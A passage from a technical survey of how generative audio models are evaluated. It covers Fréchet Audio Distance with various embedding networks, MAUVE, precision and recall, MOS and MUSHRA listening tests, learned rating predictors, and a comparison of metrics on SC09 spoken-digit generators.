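Whisper was most sensitive to scrambled order and least sensitive to signal damage, so a model could generate hissing but intelligible speech and still get a good FAD with Whisper. EnCodec showed the reverse pattern and was almost insensitive to scrambling. Whisper's high tolerance of mild variation is less impressive than it looks, because a network that ignored every change would score 1 in that column.

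VGGish, the standard choice for FAD, was the least tolerant of mild variation. Raising the pitch by one semitone gave VGGish a normalized score of 0.36, compared with 0.04 for Whisper. Jeong attributes this to classification training, which pulls the examples of each class into a tight cluster and so makes small differences look large. Tuning a generator to lower its VGGish FAD might therefore discourage natural variety in pitch and tempo.

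EnCodec's FAD also reacted oddly to lost high frequencies in speech, where it differed by a factor of 32 between removing everything above 8 kHz and removing everything above 6 kHz. This jump didn't appear with environmental sounds, so the same network can have different weaknesses on different kinds of audio.

Jeong reports a correlation of −0.67 between networks' sensitivity to changed character and their sensitivity to scrambled order, and concludes that no tested network captures both. The conclusion fits the table, but the correlation comes almost entirely from Whisper and is close to zero among the other five networks. A general trade-off therefore seems doubtful, and a network sensitive to both may be possible.

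The experiment involved no listeners or music, and generated clips usually have several faults at once. The results show what FAD responds to with each network, but not which network agrees best with human judgment.

For long piano clips, the length of audio that the network analyzes at once also matters. VGGish embeds each second separately, so cutting a recording at the boundaries between those seconds and shuffling the pieces would leave the set of embeddings unchanged. In practice the one-second windows often overlap, so the embeddings that straddle a cut would change. VGGish FAD therefore barely measures whether a melody continues sensibly from one second to the next, a quality that accounted for much of the difference between SaShiMi and SampleRNN in the YouTubeMix listening test.

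### Codec embeddings and compressed recordings

Biswas and Villemoes (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Generative Audio*, compared networks with listeners' judgments, though on compressed recordings rather than generated ones. They used a listening test in which 66 people rated 24 excerpts of speech, music and mixtures of the two, after three conventional codecs had compressed them to between 8 and 24 kilobits per second. For each compressed excerpt, Biswas and Villemoes computed the distance between its embeddings and those of the original. A network produces many embeddings per excerpt, so they could fit a Gaussian to each excerpt's embeddings.

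The table shows rank correlations with the ratings for most of the networks tested. DACe is the paper's improved version of the DAC codec, with extra training on tonal sounds such as bells. OpenL3 was trained to match sounds with video, and its versions in the table differ in how finely they divide the frequency scale.

| Network | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance (MMD) |
|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 0.66 | 0.70 |
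| DAC, 8 kilobits per second | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| DAC, 16 kilobits per second | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| DACe | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| CLAP, original version | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| CLAP, trained on general audio | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| CLAP, trained on music | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| OpenL3, music, 128 bands | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| OpenL3, music, 256 bands | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The codecs that reproduce sound better also gave better embeddings for predicting the ratings. Biswas and Villemoes suggest that a better codec learns to keep the details people hear and discard the rest. But the music version of CLAP, which was never trained to reconstruct sound, did best. The researchers attribute this to its much larger training set and its use of text.

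The choice of network affected the correlation far more than the choice of distance did. With the Fréchet distance, the correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.88 across networks, while switching to the kernel distance changed it by at most 0.09 in the table.

The Fréchet distance usually did better than the kernel distance, contrary to Chung and colleagues' result. Biswas and Villemoes suggest that means and covariances are easier to estimate reliably, and that a kernel can amplify irrelevant differences. The kernel distance did better with EnCodec, although they call the Fréchet distance's advantage consistent. It also did clearly better with the last network in the table, by 0.78 to 0.65, when they left out the deliberately muffled versions that such tests include for calibration.

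The two studies made different comparisons, so both results could be right. Chung and colleagues compared whole sets of generated sound effects with a separate set of real ones. Biswas and Villemoes compared each recording with a damaged copy of itself, so variety, missing sounds and the choice of reference set were not factors. Their results show how well a distance reflects coding damage, and may not carry over to music that is clean but incoherent.

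### How well FAD agrees with listeners

Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues designed FAD to evaluate software that cleans up music recordings (*Fréchet Audio Distance*, 2018). They distorted music artificially and found a correlation of 0.52 between FAD and listeners' judgments, compared with 0.39 for the signal-to-distortion ratio, a standard measure at the time. This was good evidence that FAD suited its original purpose, but researchers then adopted it for generated audio, which has different faults.

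Tailleur, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Correlation of Fréchet Audio Distance With Human Perception of Environmental Audio*, tested FAD on the sound-effects competition that Chung and colleagues later used. The test covered nine systems and seven kinds of sound, such as dog barks, footsteps and rain. Ninety-one people rated 20 clips for each of the 63 combinations. FAD's rank correlation with the ratings was below 0.1 when computed with VGGish and above 0.5 with the best version of PANNs, both for audio quality and for how well a clip fitted its category.

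VGGish's poor result surprised Tailleur and colleagues, since it had trained on general audio. They suggest that its training labels partly caused it, because they describe whole videos and can refer to something visible but silent. The number of features doesn't explain the gap, because reducing every embedding to 128 numbers lowered the correlations by only about 0.01.

The selection of systems may have made VGGish look worse than it is. Eight of the nine were the competition entries with the best FAD scores, presumably computed with VGGish. Systems chosen for their high rank on a measure have similar scores on it, which tends to weaken the measure's correlation with anything else.

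Chung and colleagues found a higher correlation, 0.80, for FAD on the same competition, probably because they averaged the ratings for each system. Ranking nine averages is easier than ranking 63 combinations of system and sound.

Grötschla and colleagues ran a larger comparison for music, generating 6,000 ten-second clips with 12 systems and asking more than 2,500 people to choose between pairs of clips. In half of the 15,600 questions, people chose the clip they preferred, and in the other half they chose the one that fitted a description better. FAD agreed best with the preferences when it was computed with the music version of CLAP. The published scores imply the following rank correlations.

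| Network used for FAD | All 12 systems | Without the three commercial systems |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP, trained on music | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| CLAP, trained on general audio | 0.79 | – |
| PANNs | 0.58 | about 0 |
| EnCodec | 0.53 | – |
| VGGish | 0.48 | 0.50 |

PANNs ranked the three commercial systems in the same order as listeners did, but its ranking of the other nine was unrelated to theirs. A few systems that are much better than the rest can therefore produce a respectable overall correlation. This matters for comparisons of raw-audio models, which usually include only a few systems of fairly similar quality.

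### MAUVE Audio Divergence

Huang and colleagues looked for a better combination of network and distance before testing it on listeners. For each of four kinds of damage, they made 11 versions of a music collection, each worse than the last, and checked whether a measure ranked them correctly. They lowered fidelity by adding noise, and musicality by changing the timing and pitch of notes in a score and then synthesizing clean audio from it. They reduced context by having a small MusicGen model generate music in progressively shorter blocks while seeing only the previous block. They reduced diversity by generating 5,000 clips from fewer and fewer text prompts.

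They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of versions in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The table gives averages across networks, using the best-performing layer of each.

| Measure | Fidelity | Musicality | Context | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| MAUVE | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
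| Fréchet distance | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Kernel distance (MMD) | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Precision | 0.88 | 0.12 | −0.23 | 0.39 |

Nearly every measure detected added noise, but most had trouble detecting wrong notes in clean audio. Replacing the Fréchet distance with the kernel distance didn't help. The choice of network again made a large difference. With the two best measures, musicality scores averaged 0.53 for VGGish, 0.75 for MERT (a network trained on music without labels), and 0.98 for a medium-sized MusicGen.

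MAUVE comes from research on generated text. It clusters the embeddings of real and generated clips together and counts how many of each kind fall into each cluster, giving two histograms. It then compares each histogram with mixtures of the two, so the score gets worse both when the generator misses real sounds and when it produces unreal ones. In the "five" and "nine" example, the clips halfway between the digits could form a cluster with no real recordings, which would worsen the score.

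Huang and colleagues combined MAUVE with MERT to create MAUVE Audio Divergence (MAD), where lower is better. They chose MERT over MusicGen to avoid judging one generator with another. MAD's average τ on the four tests was 0.84, compared with 0.49 for FAD with VGGish.

They then collected 2,520 human choices between clips from seven text-to-music systems. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.62 for MAD and 0.14 for FAD, whether FAD used VGGish or CLAP embeddings. This means that of the 21 pairs of systems, MAD ordered 17 as listeners did and FAD ordered 12. Random guessing would match listeners on about half.

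FAD's nine errors with VGGish all came from ranking the three MusicGen models, which are autoregressive, below three diffusion systems that listeners liked less. Results from one model family don't establish a general bias against autoregressive generators, but such a bias would distort the kind of comparison that people use FAD for. All four of MAD's errors involve one system, Stable Audio Open, which it ranked first and listeners ranked fifth.

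Huang and colleagues call MAD's correlation statistically significant, but the p-value in their table is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from MAUVE, because MAD changes both the distance and the network, and they didn't report FAD with MERT on the human choices. Grötschla and colleagues' scores, from different systems and a different reference set, imply a τ of 0.72 for FAD with the music version of CLAP and 0.29 with VGGish. Choosing a better network may therefore improve the correlation as much as changing the distance.

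MAD still depends on its network and reference recordings, doesn't score individual clips, and doesn't distinguish new music from copied training data.

### Separate scores for precision and recall

A single distance can't show whether a generator produces bad clips or misses some kinds of real ones. Precision and recall measure these two faults separately. Precision is the share of generated clips whose embeddings fall in the region occupied by real clips, and recall is the share of real clips whose embeddings fall in the region occupied by generated ones. Evaluators typically estimate each region as the union of balls centered on the embeddings in that set, where each ball reaches to its center's $k$-th nearest neighbor in the same set.

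With an ideal network, the generator that covered all ten digits but produced noise half the time would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. The generator that produced perfect clips of only five digits would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5.

In Huang and colleagues' tests, recall, which is meant to measure diversity, was the best measure overall and detected lower quality as well as lower diversity. Precision, which is meant to measure quality, was among the worst, and it did poorly even when they used the undamaged versions as the reference set.

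*How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) criticizes the standard definitions because they depend only on whether a region is occupied, not how often. If one real recording in a thousand contained a shouted digit, a generator could produce shouted digits half the time and still score perfectly on both measures. A few outliers can also greatly enlarge a region.

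Their alternative, α-precision, is the share of generated clips that fall inside the smallest region containing a share α of the real clips. If the two distributions match, α-precision equals α for every α. The generator that shouts too often would fail this test, because too few of its clips would lie in the regions for typical speech. A matching measure, β-recall, swaps the roles of real and generated clips. When α-precision equals α and β-recall equals β at every level, the distributions of embeddings are identical.

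Copying passes all of these tests, since replayed training data has the right distribution. Alaa and colleagues therefore add a third score, authenticity. They treat the generator's output as a mixture,

$$P_g = A\,P'_g + (1-A)\,\delta_{g,\epsilon},$$

in which $P'_g$ produces new clips and $\delta_{g,\epsilon}$ produces training clips with a little noise added. Authenticity is $A$, the share of clips that are new. A statistical test estimates it from the distance between each generated clip and the nearest training example. Unlike a Fréchet distance, this gives a verdict on each clip, so an evaluator can also use it to find and remove copies. For audio, it would still depend on the embedding. A digit classifier that mostly ignores the speaker's voice might make a new speaker's "seven" look like a copy of an old one.

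## Listening tests and automatic predictors of listener ratings

Researchers usually judge an automatic score by how well it agrees with the results of listening tests. Those results depend partly on who listens, what question they answer and which other clips they hear.

### How a MOS test works

In a MOS test, people hear clips one at a time and rate each from 1 to 5. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *MelGAN*, describe a typical procedure. They mixed clips from several vocoders with real recordings and recruited 200 English speakers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person wore headphones and rated 15 randomly chosen clips without knowing where they came from. If a model's clips receive $N$ ratings $r_1,\dots,r_N$ with standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, its MOS and the usual 95 percent confidence interval are

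$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} r_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat\mu\pm 1.96\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

With 600 ratings and a standard deviation of 1, the interval is ±0.08.

This formula assumes that the ratings are independent, but a strict listener gives low ratings to every clip, and a bad clip gets low ratings from every listener. Suppose $R$ people each rate the same $C$ clips from a model. If ratings vary by $\sigma_r$ between raters, by $\sigma_c$ between clips and by a further $\sigma_e$ at random, the variance of the MOS is

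$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{C}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{RC}.$$

With 20 raters, 30 clips, $\sigma_r=\sigma_c=0.5$ and $\sigma_e=0.8$, the usual formula gives an interval of ±0.09 because it treats the 600 ratings as independent. The correct interval is ±0.29, and having the same people rate the same clips again would barely narrow it. When every rater hears every model, differences in strictness between raters partly cancel out of the comparison, but differences between clips don't.

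In *MOS vs. AB*, Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023) measured this error by rerunning 113 of Google's speech listening tests. Each test had about 1,000 clips with one rating per clip. If a score has standard error $\sigma$, two runs should differ by $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average. With $\sigma$ from the usual formula, two runs of a MOS test should have differed by an average of 0.024 points, but they differed by 0.068, 2.8 times as much.

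Resampling whole listeners instead of individual ratings gave a much better prediction, 0.069. Shuffling the ratings among listeners first brought the estimate back down to nearly the usual one, so the extra uncertainty came from listeners' rating habits. Both runs used the same clips, so the experiment doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of clips. This omission matters little with 1,000 clips but a lot with 30.

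The published ± values for the piano listening test on YouTubeMix are almost certainly confidence intervals of the usual kind. The real recordings received at most 500 musicality ratings, with an average of 4.59. With 500 ratings, the standard error would be only 0.054 even if every rating were a 1 or a 5, so the published ±0.07 can't be a standard error unless Goel and colleagues discarded at least 30 percent of the ratings. Because the test used only 30 clips per model, the small difference in fidelity between SampleRNN and SaShiMi is even less certain than the intervals suggest.

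*Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations* (Finkelstein, Camp and Clark, 2023) adds that individual raters change their behavior over time, which the standard interval doesn't account for. An evaluator can correct for a rater's strictness by calculating how much their scores differ on average from other people's scores for the same clips, then subtracting that difference, as *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) proposes. This removes a known bias but can't supply the opinions of people who didn't take part.

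### How the other clips change a score

Listeners tend to use the whole rating scale, however good or bad the clips are, which is called range-equalizing bias. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) started with BVCC, a collection of ratings for 187 sources of speech, mostly synthesis systems from many years. Cooper and Yamagishi ran new tests on the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 sources, then compared the results for the top 11, which were in every test and make up 55 pairs.

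| Sources in the test | Significant differences among the top 11 | Rank correlation with the original test |
|---|---|---|
| 187 | 2 | – |
| 93 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 17 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 25 | 0.31 |

In the original test, nobody gave a clip from the top 11 systems a rating of 1. When listeners heard only those 11 systems, many clips got a 1, and one system's MOS fell by 1.28 points. A test thus hides differences between good systems when it covers a wide range of quality and exaggerates them when the range is narrow. Listeners still chose high ratings more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality.

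Some of the drop could be regression to the mean, because Cooper and Yamagishi chose the systems for their high original scores. But each system had about 300 original ratings, so chance errors should be much smaller than a point. The new tests also had different listeners, which may explain part of the change. The systems that changed order hadn't differed significantly in the original test, so the correlation fell mostly because the original ranking was uncertain.

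This bias may partly explain why published scores for the same system have fallen over time. Cooper and Yamagishi note that Tacotron 2, a text-to-speech model, had a MOS of 4.53 in its 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. *MUSHRA-1S* (2025) adds that listeners' idea of "excellent" changes as they hear better systems. The Tacotron 2 scores also came from tests with different sentences, listeners and versions of the model, so comparing them can't isolate the cause of the decline.

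Listener scores from different papers can't be compared directly, as two vocoder tests show. Prenger and colleagues' listeners gave Griffin-Lim 3.82 and WaveNet 3.89. In Kumar and colleagues' test, which used the same collection of recordings, Griffin-Lim got 1.57 and WaveNet 4.05. Adding a constant to one set of scores wouldn't help, because the gap between the two methods is under 0.1 points in one test and almost 2.5 in the other. Prenger's group gave Griffin-Lim a full spectrogram, while Kumar's group used reduced ones, so Griffin-Lim's output probably sounded different too.

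### Who listens and what they are asked

Different groups of listeners can rank systems differently, even when they hear the same clips. In *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023) used 50 sentences spoken by a person and by three text-to-speech models, FastSpeech2, Tacotron 2 and VITS. They first recruited Mechanical Turk workers with at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 95 percent. These workers gave VITS and the human recordings the same score, 3.74, and rated FastSpeech2 slightly above Tacotron 2.

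The researchers then asked 90 workers with the same qualifications to pick the more natural clip in ten pairs, each with one human and one synthetic recording. More than half showed no consistent preference for the human voice. The 29 who chose it more than seven times out of ten then rated the clips. They gave human speech 4.16 and VITS 3.96, and rated Tacotron 2 (3.51) clearly above FastSpeech2 (3.17). An approval rate therefore doesn't show that a worker can hear, or is listening for, the differences under study. The check in the YouTubeMix test was easier to pass, since most of its check clips were noise.

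Ratings also varied by country. Workers in the United States rated all three models between 3.73 and 3.79, while workers in the United Kingdom rated them between 2.64 and 3.17. Chiang and colleagues suggest that accents, headphones or tolerance for unnatural speech could explain the difference.

They then tried four versions of the instructions with American listeners from another recruitment site, Prolific.

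| Instructions | FastSpeech2 | Tacotron 2 | VITS | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate naturalness, with one-word labels | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.40 | 4.28 |
| Rate naturalness, with explained labels | 3.06 | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.96 |
| Rate the level of distortion | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 4.57 |
| Rate naturalness, considering fluency, prosody, intonation, distortion and noise | 2.96 | 3.10 | 2.95 | 3.89 |

VITS ranks first, second, first and last across the versions of the question. The high score for low distortion is probably a real effect of the question, but several of the other differences are within the confidence intervals. Each version was taken by a different group of only nine people, so some of the changes may reflect the listeners rather than the wording. Camp and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that recommends at least 30 listeners.

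Papers often leave out the details needed to judge such effects. Of the 80 speech synthesis papers from 2022 that Chiang and colleagues surveyed, 62 didn't name the recruitment platform and 51 didn't report the instructions. Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Stuck in the MOS pit*, found that many papers don't make clear whether listeners rated naturalness or overall quality. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) warns that researchers often say they ran a standard MOS test when they asked listeners a different question.

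### MUSHRA and preference tests

In a MUSHRA test, listeners compare several versions of the same sound side by side and rate each from 0 to 100. The set includes a hidden copy of the original and at least one deliberately degraded version, called an anchor. These give listeners a common range, and the test usually needs fewer listeners than MOS, according to *Review of end-to-end speech synthesis technology based on deep learning* (2021). But a listener can compare only a few versions at once. *MUSHRA-1S* cites a recommended maximum of 12 in the laboratory and finds that five or six work best online.

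MUSHRA scores can also shift with the quality of the other clips in the test. Cooper and Yamagishi describe an experiment in which this happened even though the anchors stayed the same. For generated speech, the hidden original can also bias ratings. Gulati, Sankar and colleagues found in *Rethinking MUSHRA* that asking listeners to match a human reference unfairly penalizes systems that sound better than the reference.

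SaShiMi and similar models generate new spoken digits or music without copying a particular recording, so there is no original to hide among the versions. Modrzejewski and colleagues recommend preference tests for this kind of output.

In a preference test, often called an AB test, a listener hears two clips and chooses the better one. Some versions ask how much better it is, on a scale from −3 to +3. Camp and colleagues compared the reliability of this seven-point version and separate MOS tests. Across repeated runs, the AB results had a correlation of 0.975, while the difference between two separately measured MOS values had a correlation of 0.835. The intervals for AB scores were also too narrow, by a factor of 1.7 compared with 2.8 for MOS.

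Most pairs in that experiment were close in quality, where small errors matter most. When Camp and colleagues instead paired the MOS tests at random, which made the quality gaps larger, the correlation between runs rose to 0.945. Separate MOS tests can therefore distinguish a good system from a bad one, but a direct comparison is better for two similar systems.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems. A comparison of 27 systems has 351 pairs, although *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that an algorithm for choosing which pairs to test reduced this to 83 without losing accuracy. Evaluators can then combine the choices into one ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system $i$ a strength $s_i$ and assumes that

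$$\Pr(\text{a listener prefers } A \text{ to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

In Grötschla and colleagues' music survey, Suno v3.5 had a strength of 1.184 and the large MusicGen model 0.102. This difference predicts that people would choose Suno's clip over MusicGen's about 75 percent of the time. The strengths don't measure absolute quality, because only the differences between them are meaningful, so the better of two systems may still sound bad.

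### Measures that need the original recording

The oldest automatic measures compare a damaged recording with the original. PESQ estimates how loud each one sounds and measures the difference. ViSQOL compares their spectrograms, using frequency bands modeled on the ear. Duman and Dirik (2026), in *WTMOS*, write that both were developed for problems such as telephone quality and compression, where an original always exists.

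They can also score a vocoder, because its input spectrogram comes from a real recording. An unconditional generator's output has no matching recording. An evaluator could pair a generated "seven" with a real one, but two people saying "seven" perfectly would differ in pitch, timing and accent, and the measure would count those differences as damage. A newer method, NORESQA, learns to compare the quality of recordings with different content, so any clean recording can serve as the reference. However, its scores depend on its training data, as do those of predictors that use no reference.

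### Predicting ratings from the clip alone

A learned predictor is a network trained on clips and their human ratings. Given a new clip, it outputs an estimated MOS. Three are common in speech research:

- **NISQA** learned from speech with network faults such as dropouts, across 81 datasets.
- **DNSMOS** learned to judge the output of noise-removal software, and also estimates separate scores for the speech and the background noise.
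- **UTMOS** combines several networks pretrained on unlabeled speech and learned from the synthetic speech in BVCC.

*MuQ-Eval* (Zhu, Chen and Li, 2026) cites correlations with listener ratings of 0.80 to 0.95 for NISQA and up to 0.98 for DNSMOS. The correlations can be much lower on other collections. *UrgentMOS* (2026) tested all three on several sets of human ratings, and the rank correlations are shown below.

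| Rated clips | DNSMOS | NISQA | UTMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BVCC, synthetic and converted voices | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| A NISQA test set, damaged speech | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| URGENT 2024, speech after noise removal | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| TMHINT-QI, noisy and cleaned Mandarin speech | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| SOMOS, synthetic speech | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.42 |

NISQA and UTMOS do best on data related to their own training sets. On SOMOS, DNSMOS and NISQA scores are unrelated to listener ratings. One likely reason is that the SOMOS systems all produce the same voice through the same vocoder, so they differ mainly in intonation and timing, which a network that learned to detect noise and dropouts would mostly miss. The ratings are not too noisy to predict, because the paper's own predictor reached 0.63.

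Duman and Dirik combined 19 datasets with over 130,000 rated clips and tested their predictors on datasets left out of training. Retraining the whole network gave the best results on familiar data, while freezing the pretrained speech network worked better on unfamiliar data. The frozen version had a mean squared error of 0.36 on URGENT 2024, a typical error of 0.6 points per clip, which is larger than the difference between many of the models researchers want to compare.

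Averaging over many clips reduces random errors, but not an error that affects all of one model's clips in the same way. *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences* (2026) therefore checked whether predictors rank pairs of speech-enhancement systems in the same order as listeners. Even the best predictor on its best dataset got about 23 percent of pairs wrong, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

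High-quality systems are even harder to score. Cooper and Yamagishi note that entrants in a 2022 prediction contest found bad clips easy to score but had difficulty with good ones. Predictors' scores also depend on the context of the listening tests used to train them. If a clip's rating can drop by a full point when the surrounding clips are better, a network given only the clip cannot predict both ratings correctly.

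Predicted ratings of spoken digits therefore call for caution. SC09 contains one-second words recorded on ordinary phones and laptops, and the autoregressive models that generate them also add 8-bit rounding noise. Most predictors were trained on whole sentences. Makarov and Gerkmann obtained a higher predicted rating by steering a diffusion model with a classifier, but this is weak evidence that people would prefer its digits.

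### Predictors for music

Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics scores speech, music and other sounds on four scales, including production quality and enjoyment. Zhu and colleagues cite a correlation of only 0.2 between its predictions and people's preferences for generated music, and a second study that found a correlation of about 0.2 across five sets of music ratings. A general enjoyment score evidently doesn't guarantee agreement with listeners about a particular set of generators.

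The predictor MuQ-Eval learned from 2,748 clips by 31 text-to-music systems, with five expert ratings per clip. It adds a small output network to MuQ, a network already trained on unlabeled music, and trains only the added part. Its rank correlation with the experts was 0.957 for system averages and 0.838 for individual clips. But clips from all 31 systems appeared in both the training and the test data. The predictor could therefore learn what each system sounds like and how experts usually rated it, so these correlations don't show how well it would rank a new system.

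Zhu and colleagues also damaged 114 highly rated clips and recorded how often the score fell. In this test, 0.50 is chance.

| Change to the clip | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed as MP3 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Noise added | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Pitch raised or lowered | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Tempo changed | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

MuQ-Eval detects obvious noise and compression, but mild noise raised its score more often than it lowered it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the predictor is insensitive to distortions of musical structure. Their pitch-shift test doesn't quite support this, because raising every note by the same amount leaves the melody and harmony intact, and many listeners wouldn't consider the result worse. Changing individual notes or shuffling phrases would be a better test for the wandering piano music that waveform models produce.

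Modrzejewski and colleagues report that some predictors trained on SongEval, a dataset of song ratings, use genre as a shortcut and score pop music too high. Such a predictor could favor one piano model over another because of the style of its music.

A generator trained to maximize a predictor's score can also learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe a case in which reinforcement learning made a live accompaniment system coherent but repetitive. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) raises the same concern for speech. Once a model has been trained to maximize a predictor's score, that score is no longer independent evidence that the model improved.

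### Likelihood under a separate audio model

Another way to score a clip without human ratings is to ask how probable it is under an audio model trained on real recordings. SpeechLMScore, introduced in 2022, converts speech into a sequence of learned units $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and calculates

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log J(z_i\mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1}),$$

where $J$ is a language model trained on units from real speech. A higher value means that the clip is more predictable to $J$.

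This score measures how well another model predicts the generator's audio, so it differs from the generator's test NLL. It therefore works for WaveGAN and DiffWave too, and can detect implausible sequences of sounds.

Its main weakness follows from the split of NLL into entropy and divergence. If clips come from a generator with distribution $Q$, their average NLL under $J$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[-\log_2 J(x)]=H(Q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,J).$$

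A generator can lower this total by sounding more like the recordings that $J$ learned from, or by producing less variety. Even if $J$ matched the distribution of real audio exactly, a generator that always output $J$'s most probable clip would score better than a perfect generator. In the earlier hiss example, that clip is silence. Repetition can cause the same problem in music, since a loop becomes easy to predict after a few rounds.

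Converting audio into units can also hide differences in sound quality. If the units mainly record which speech sounds occur, two clips with the same words may score nearly the same even when one is hissy or metallic.

These measures can still be useful when the generators produce similar amounts of variety. Zhu and colleagues describe a study in which signals from inside a frozen MusicGen model, including its loss on a clip's tokens, predicted human ratings well. Modrzejewski and colleagues list a 2026 measure by Ziv and colleagues that also uses a generative model to score quality and needs no reference recordings. It ranked generators consistently with human judgments, but this result comes only from an evaluation by its developers. A MusicGen-based score might be biased toward MusicGen's own output, so a comparison that includes MusicGen should use a different model to score the clips.

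### What ratings of single clips miss

Human ratings, which researchers often call the ground truth, are a reasonable standard for questions about a single clip, such as whether it sounds noisy. But some of a model's faults appear only across a whole set of its clips, so listeners who rate one clip at a time can miss them.

A generator that only plays back one excellent recording would get an excellent MOS. Listeners may not notice less extreme repetition, even after hearing several clips. Suppose a piano generator picks at random from 100 stored recordings. Someone who hears three clips has a 3 percent chance of hearing a repeat, while someone who hears 20 has an 87 percent chance. Most MOS tests give each person only a few clips from each model and don't include a question about repetition.

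Listeners can't recognize clips copied from the training data either, because they don't know that data. Evaluators can play listeners a batch of clips and ask how varied they are, as Donahue and colleagues did with digits, but listeners can't tell from ten clips that a model leaves out a rare accent.

Averages also hide disagreement between listeners. If half the listeners rate a model's music 5 and the other half rate it 1, its MOS is 3, the same as for a model that everyone rates 3. Modrzejewski and colleagues point out that low agreement can reflect real differences in taste rather than a bad test. They recommend reporting results for experts and ordinary listeners separately.

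Ratings depend partly on who the listeners are. Grötschla and colleagues recruited fluent English speakers aged 18 to 34 who used music streaming services. For the longer tracks, which came from the commercial systems and the real-music dataset, they played the ten seconds with the highest average energy. Classical pianists listening to complete pieces might produce a different ranking.

Preference tests don't remove this problem, and they may not produce a consistent ranking. Suppose one third of listeners rank three models in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The group has no best model, even though each listener's ranking is consistent. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same strength and predict an even split for each pair, although listeners divide two to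 one.

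## How the measures rank the same models of spoken digits

SC09 is the only dataset for which researchers have published likelihoods, classifier-based scores and listener ratings of the same raw-audio models. The table combines results from three papers. Goel and colleagues tested SampleRNN, WaveNet, the smaller SaShiMi, WaveGAN and both diffusion models. The figures for the larger SaShiMi and for Mamba come from *Mamba*, and those for HarmonicRNN come from Szewczyk and colleagues. Lower is better for NLL, FID and the AM score, and higher is better for the other measures. A dash marks a value that the papers don't give.

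| Model | Parameters (millions) | NLL | FID | IS | mIS | AM | Quality | Ease of understanding | Speaker diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SampleRNN | 35.0 | 2.042 | 8.96 | 1.71 | 3.02 | 1.76 | 1.18 | 1.37 | 2.26 |
| WaveNet | 4.2 | 1.925 | 5.08 | 2.27 | 5.80 | 1.47 | 1.59 | 1.72 | 2.70 |
| SaShiMi, smaller | 4.1 | 1.891 | 1.99 | 4.12 | 24.57 | 0.90 | 3.29 | 3.53 | 3.26 |
| SaShiMi, larger | 5.8 | 1.873 | 1.99 | 5.13 | 42.57 | 0.74 | – | – | – |
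| Mamba, smaller | 6.1 | 1.852 | 0.94 | 6.26 | 88.54 | 0.52 | – | – | – |
| Mamba, larger | 24.3 | 1.860 | 0.67 | 7.33 | 144.9 | 0.36 | – | – | – |
| HarmonicRNN | 7.3 | 1.854 | 0.46 | 6.46 | – | – | – | – | – |
| HarmonicRNN, one pooling layer | – | 1.853 | 6.85 | 2.03 | – | – | – | – | – |
| HarmonicRNN, no pooling | – | 1.852 | 2.95 | 3.33 | – | – | – | – | – |
| HarmonicRNN, four-group pooling | 7.4 | 1.848 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
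| WaveGAN | 19.1 | – | 2.03 | 4.90 | 36.10 | 0.80 | 2.98 | 3.27 | 3.25 |
| DiffWave | 24.1 | – | 1.92 | 5.26 | 51.21 | 0.68 | 4.03 | 4.15 | 3.45 |
| DiffWave with SaShiMi | 23.0 | – | 1.42 | 5.94 | 69.17 | 0.59 | 4.20 | 4.33 | 3.28 |
| Real test recordings | – | – | 0.02 | 8.33 | 257.6 | 0.19 | 4.04 | 4.27 | 3.59 |

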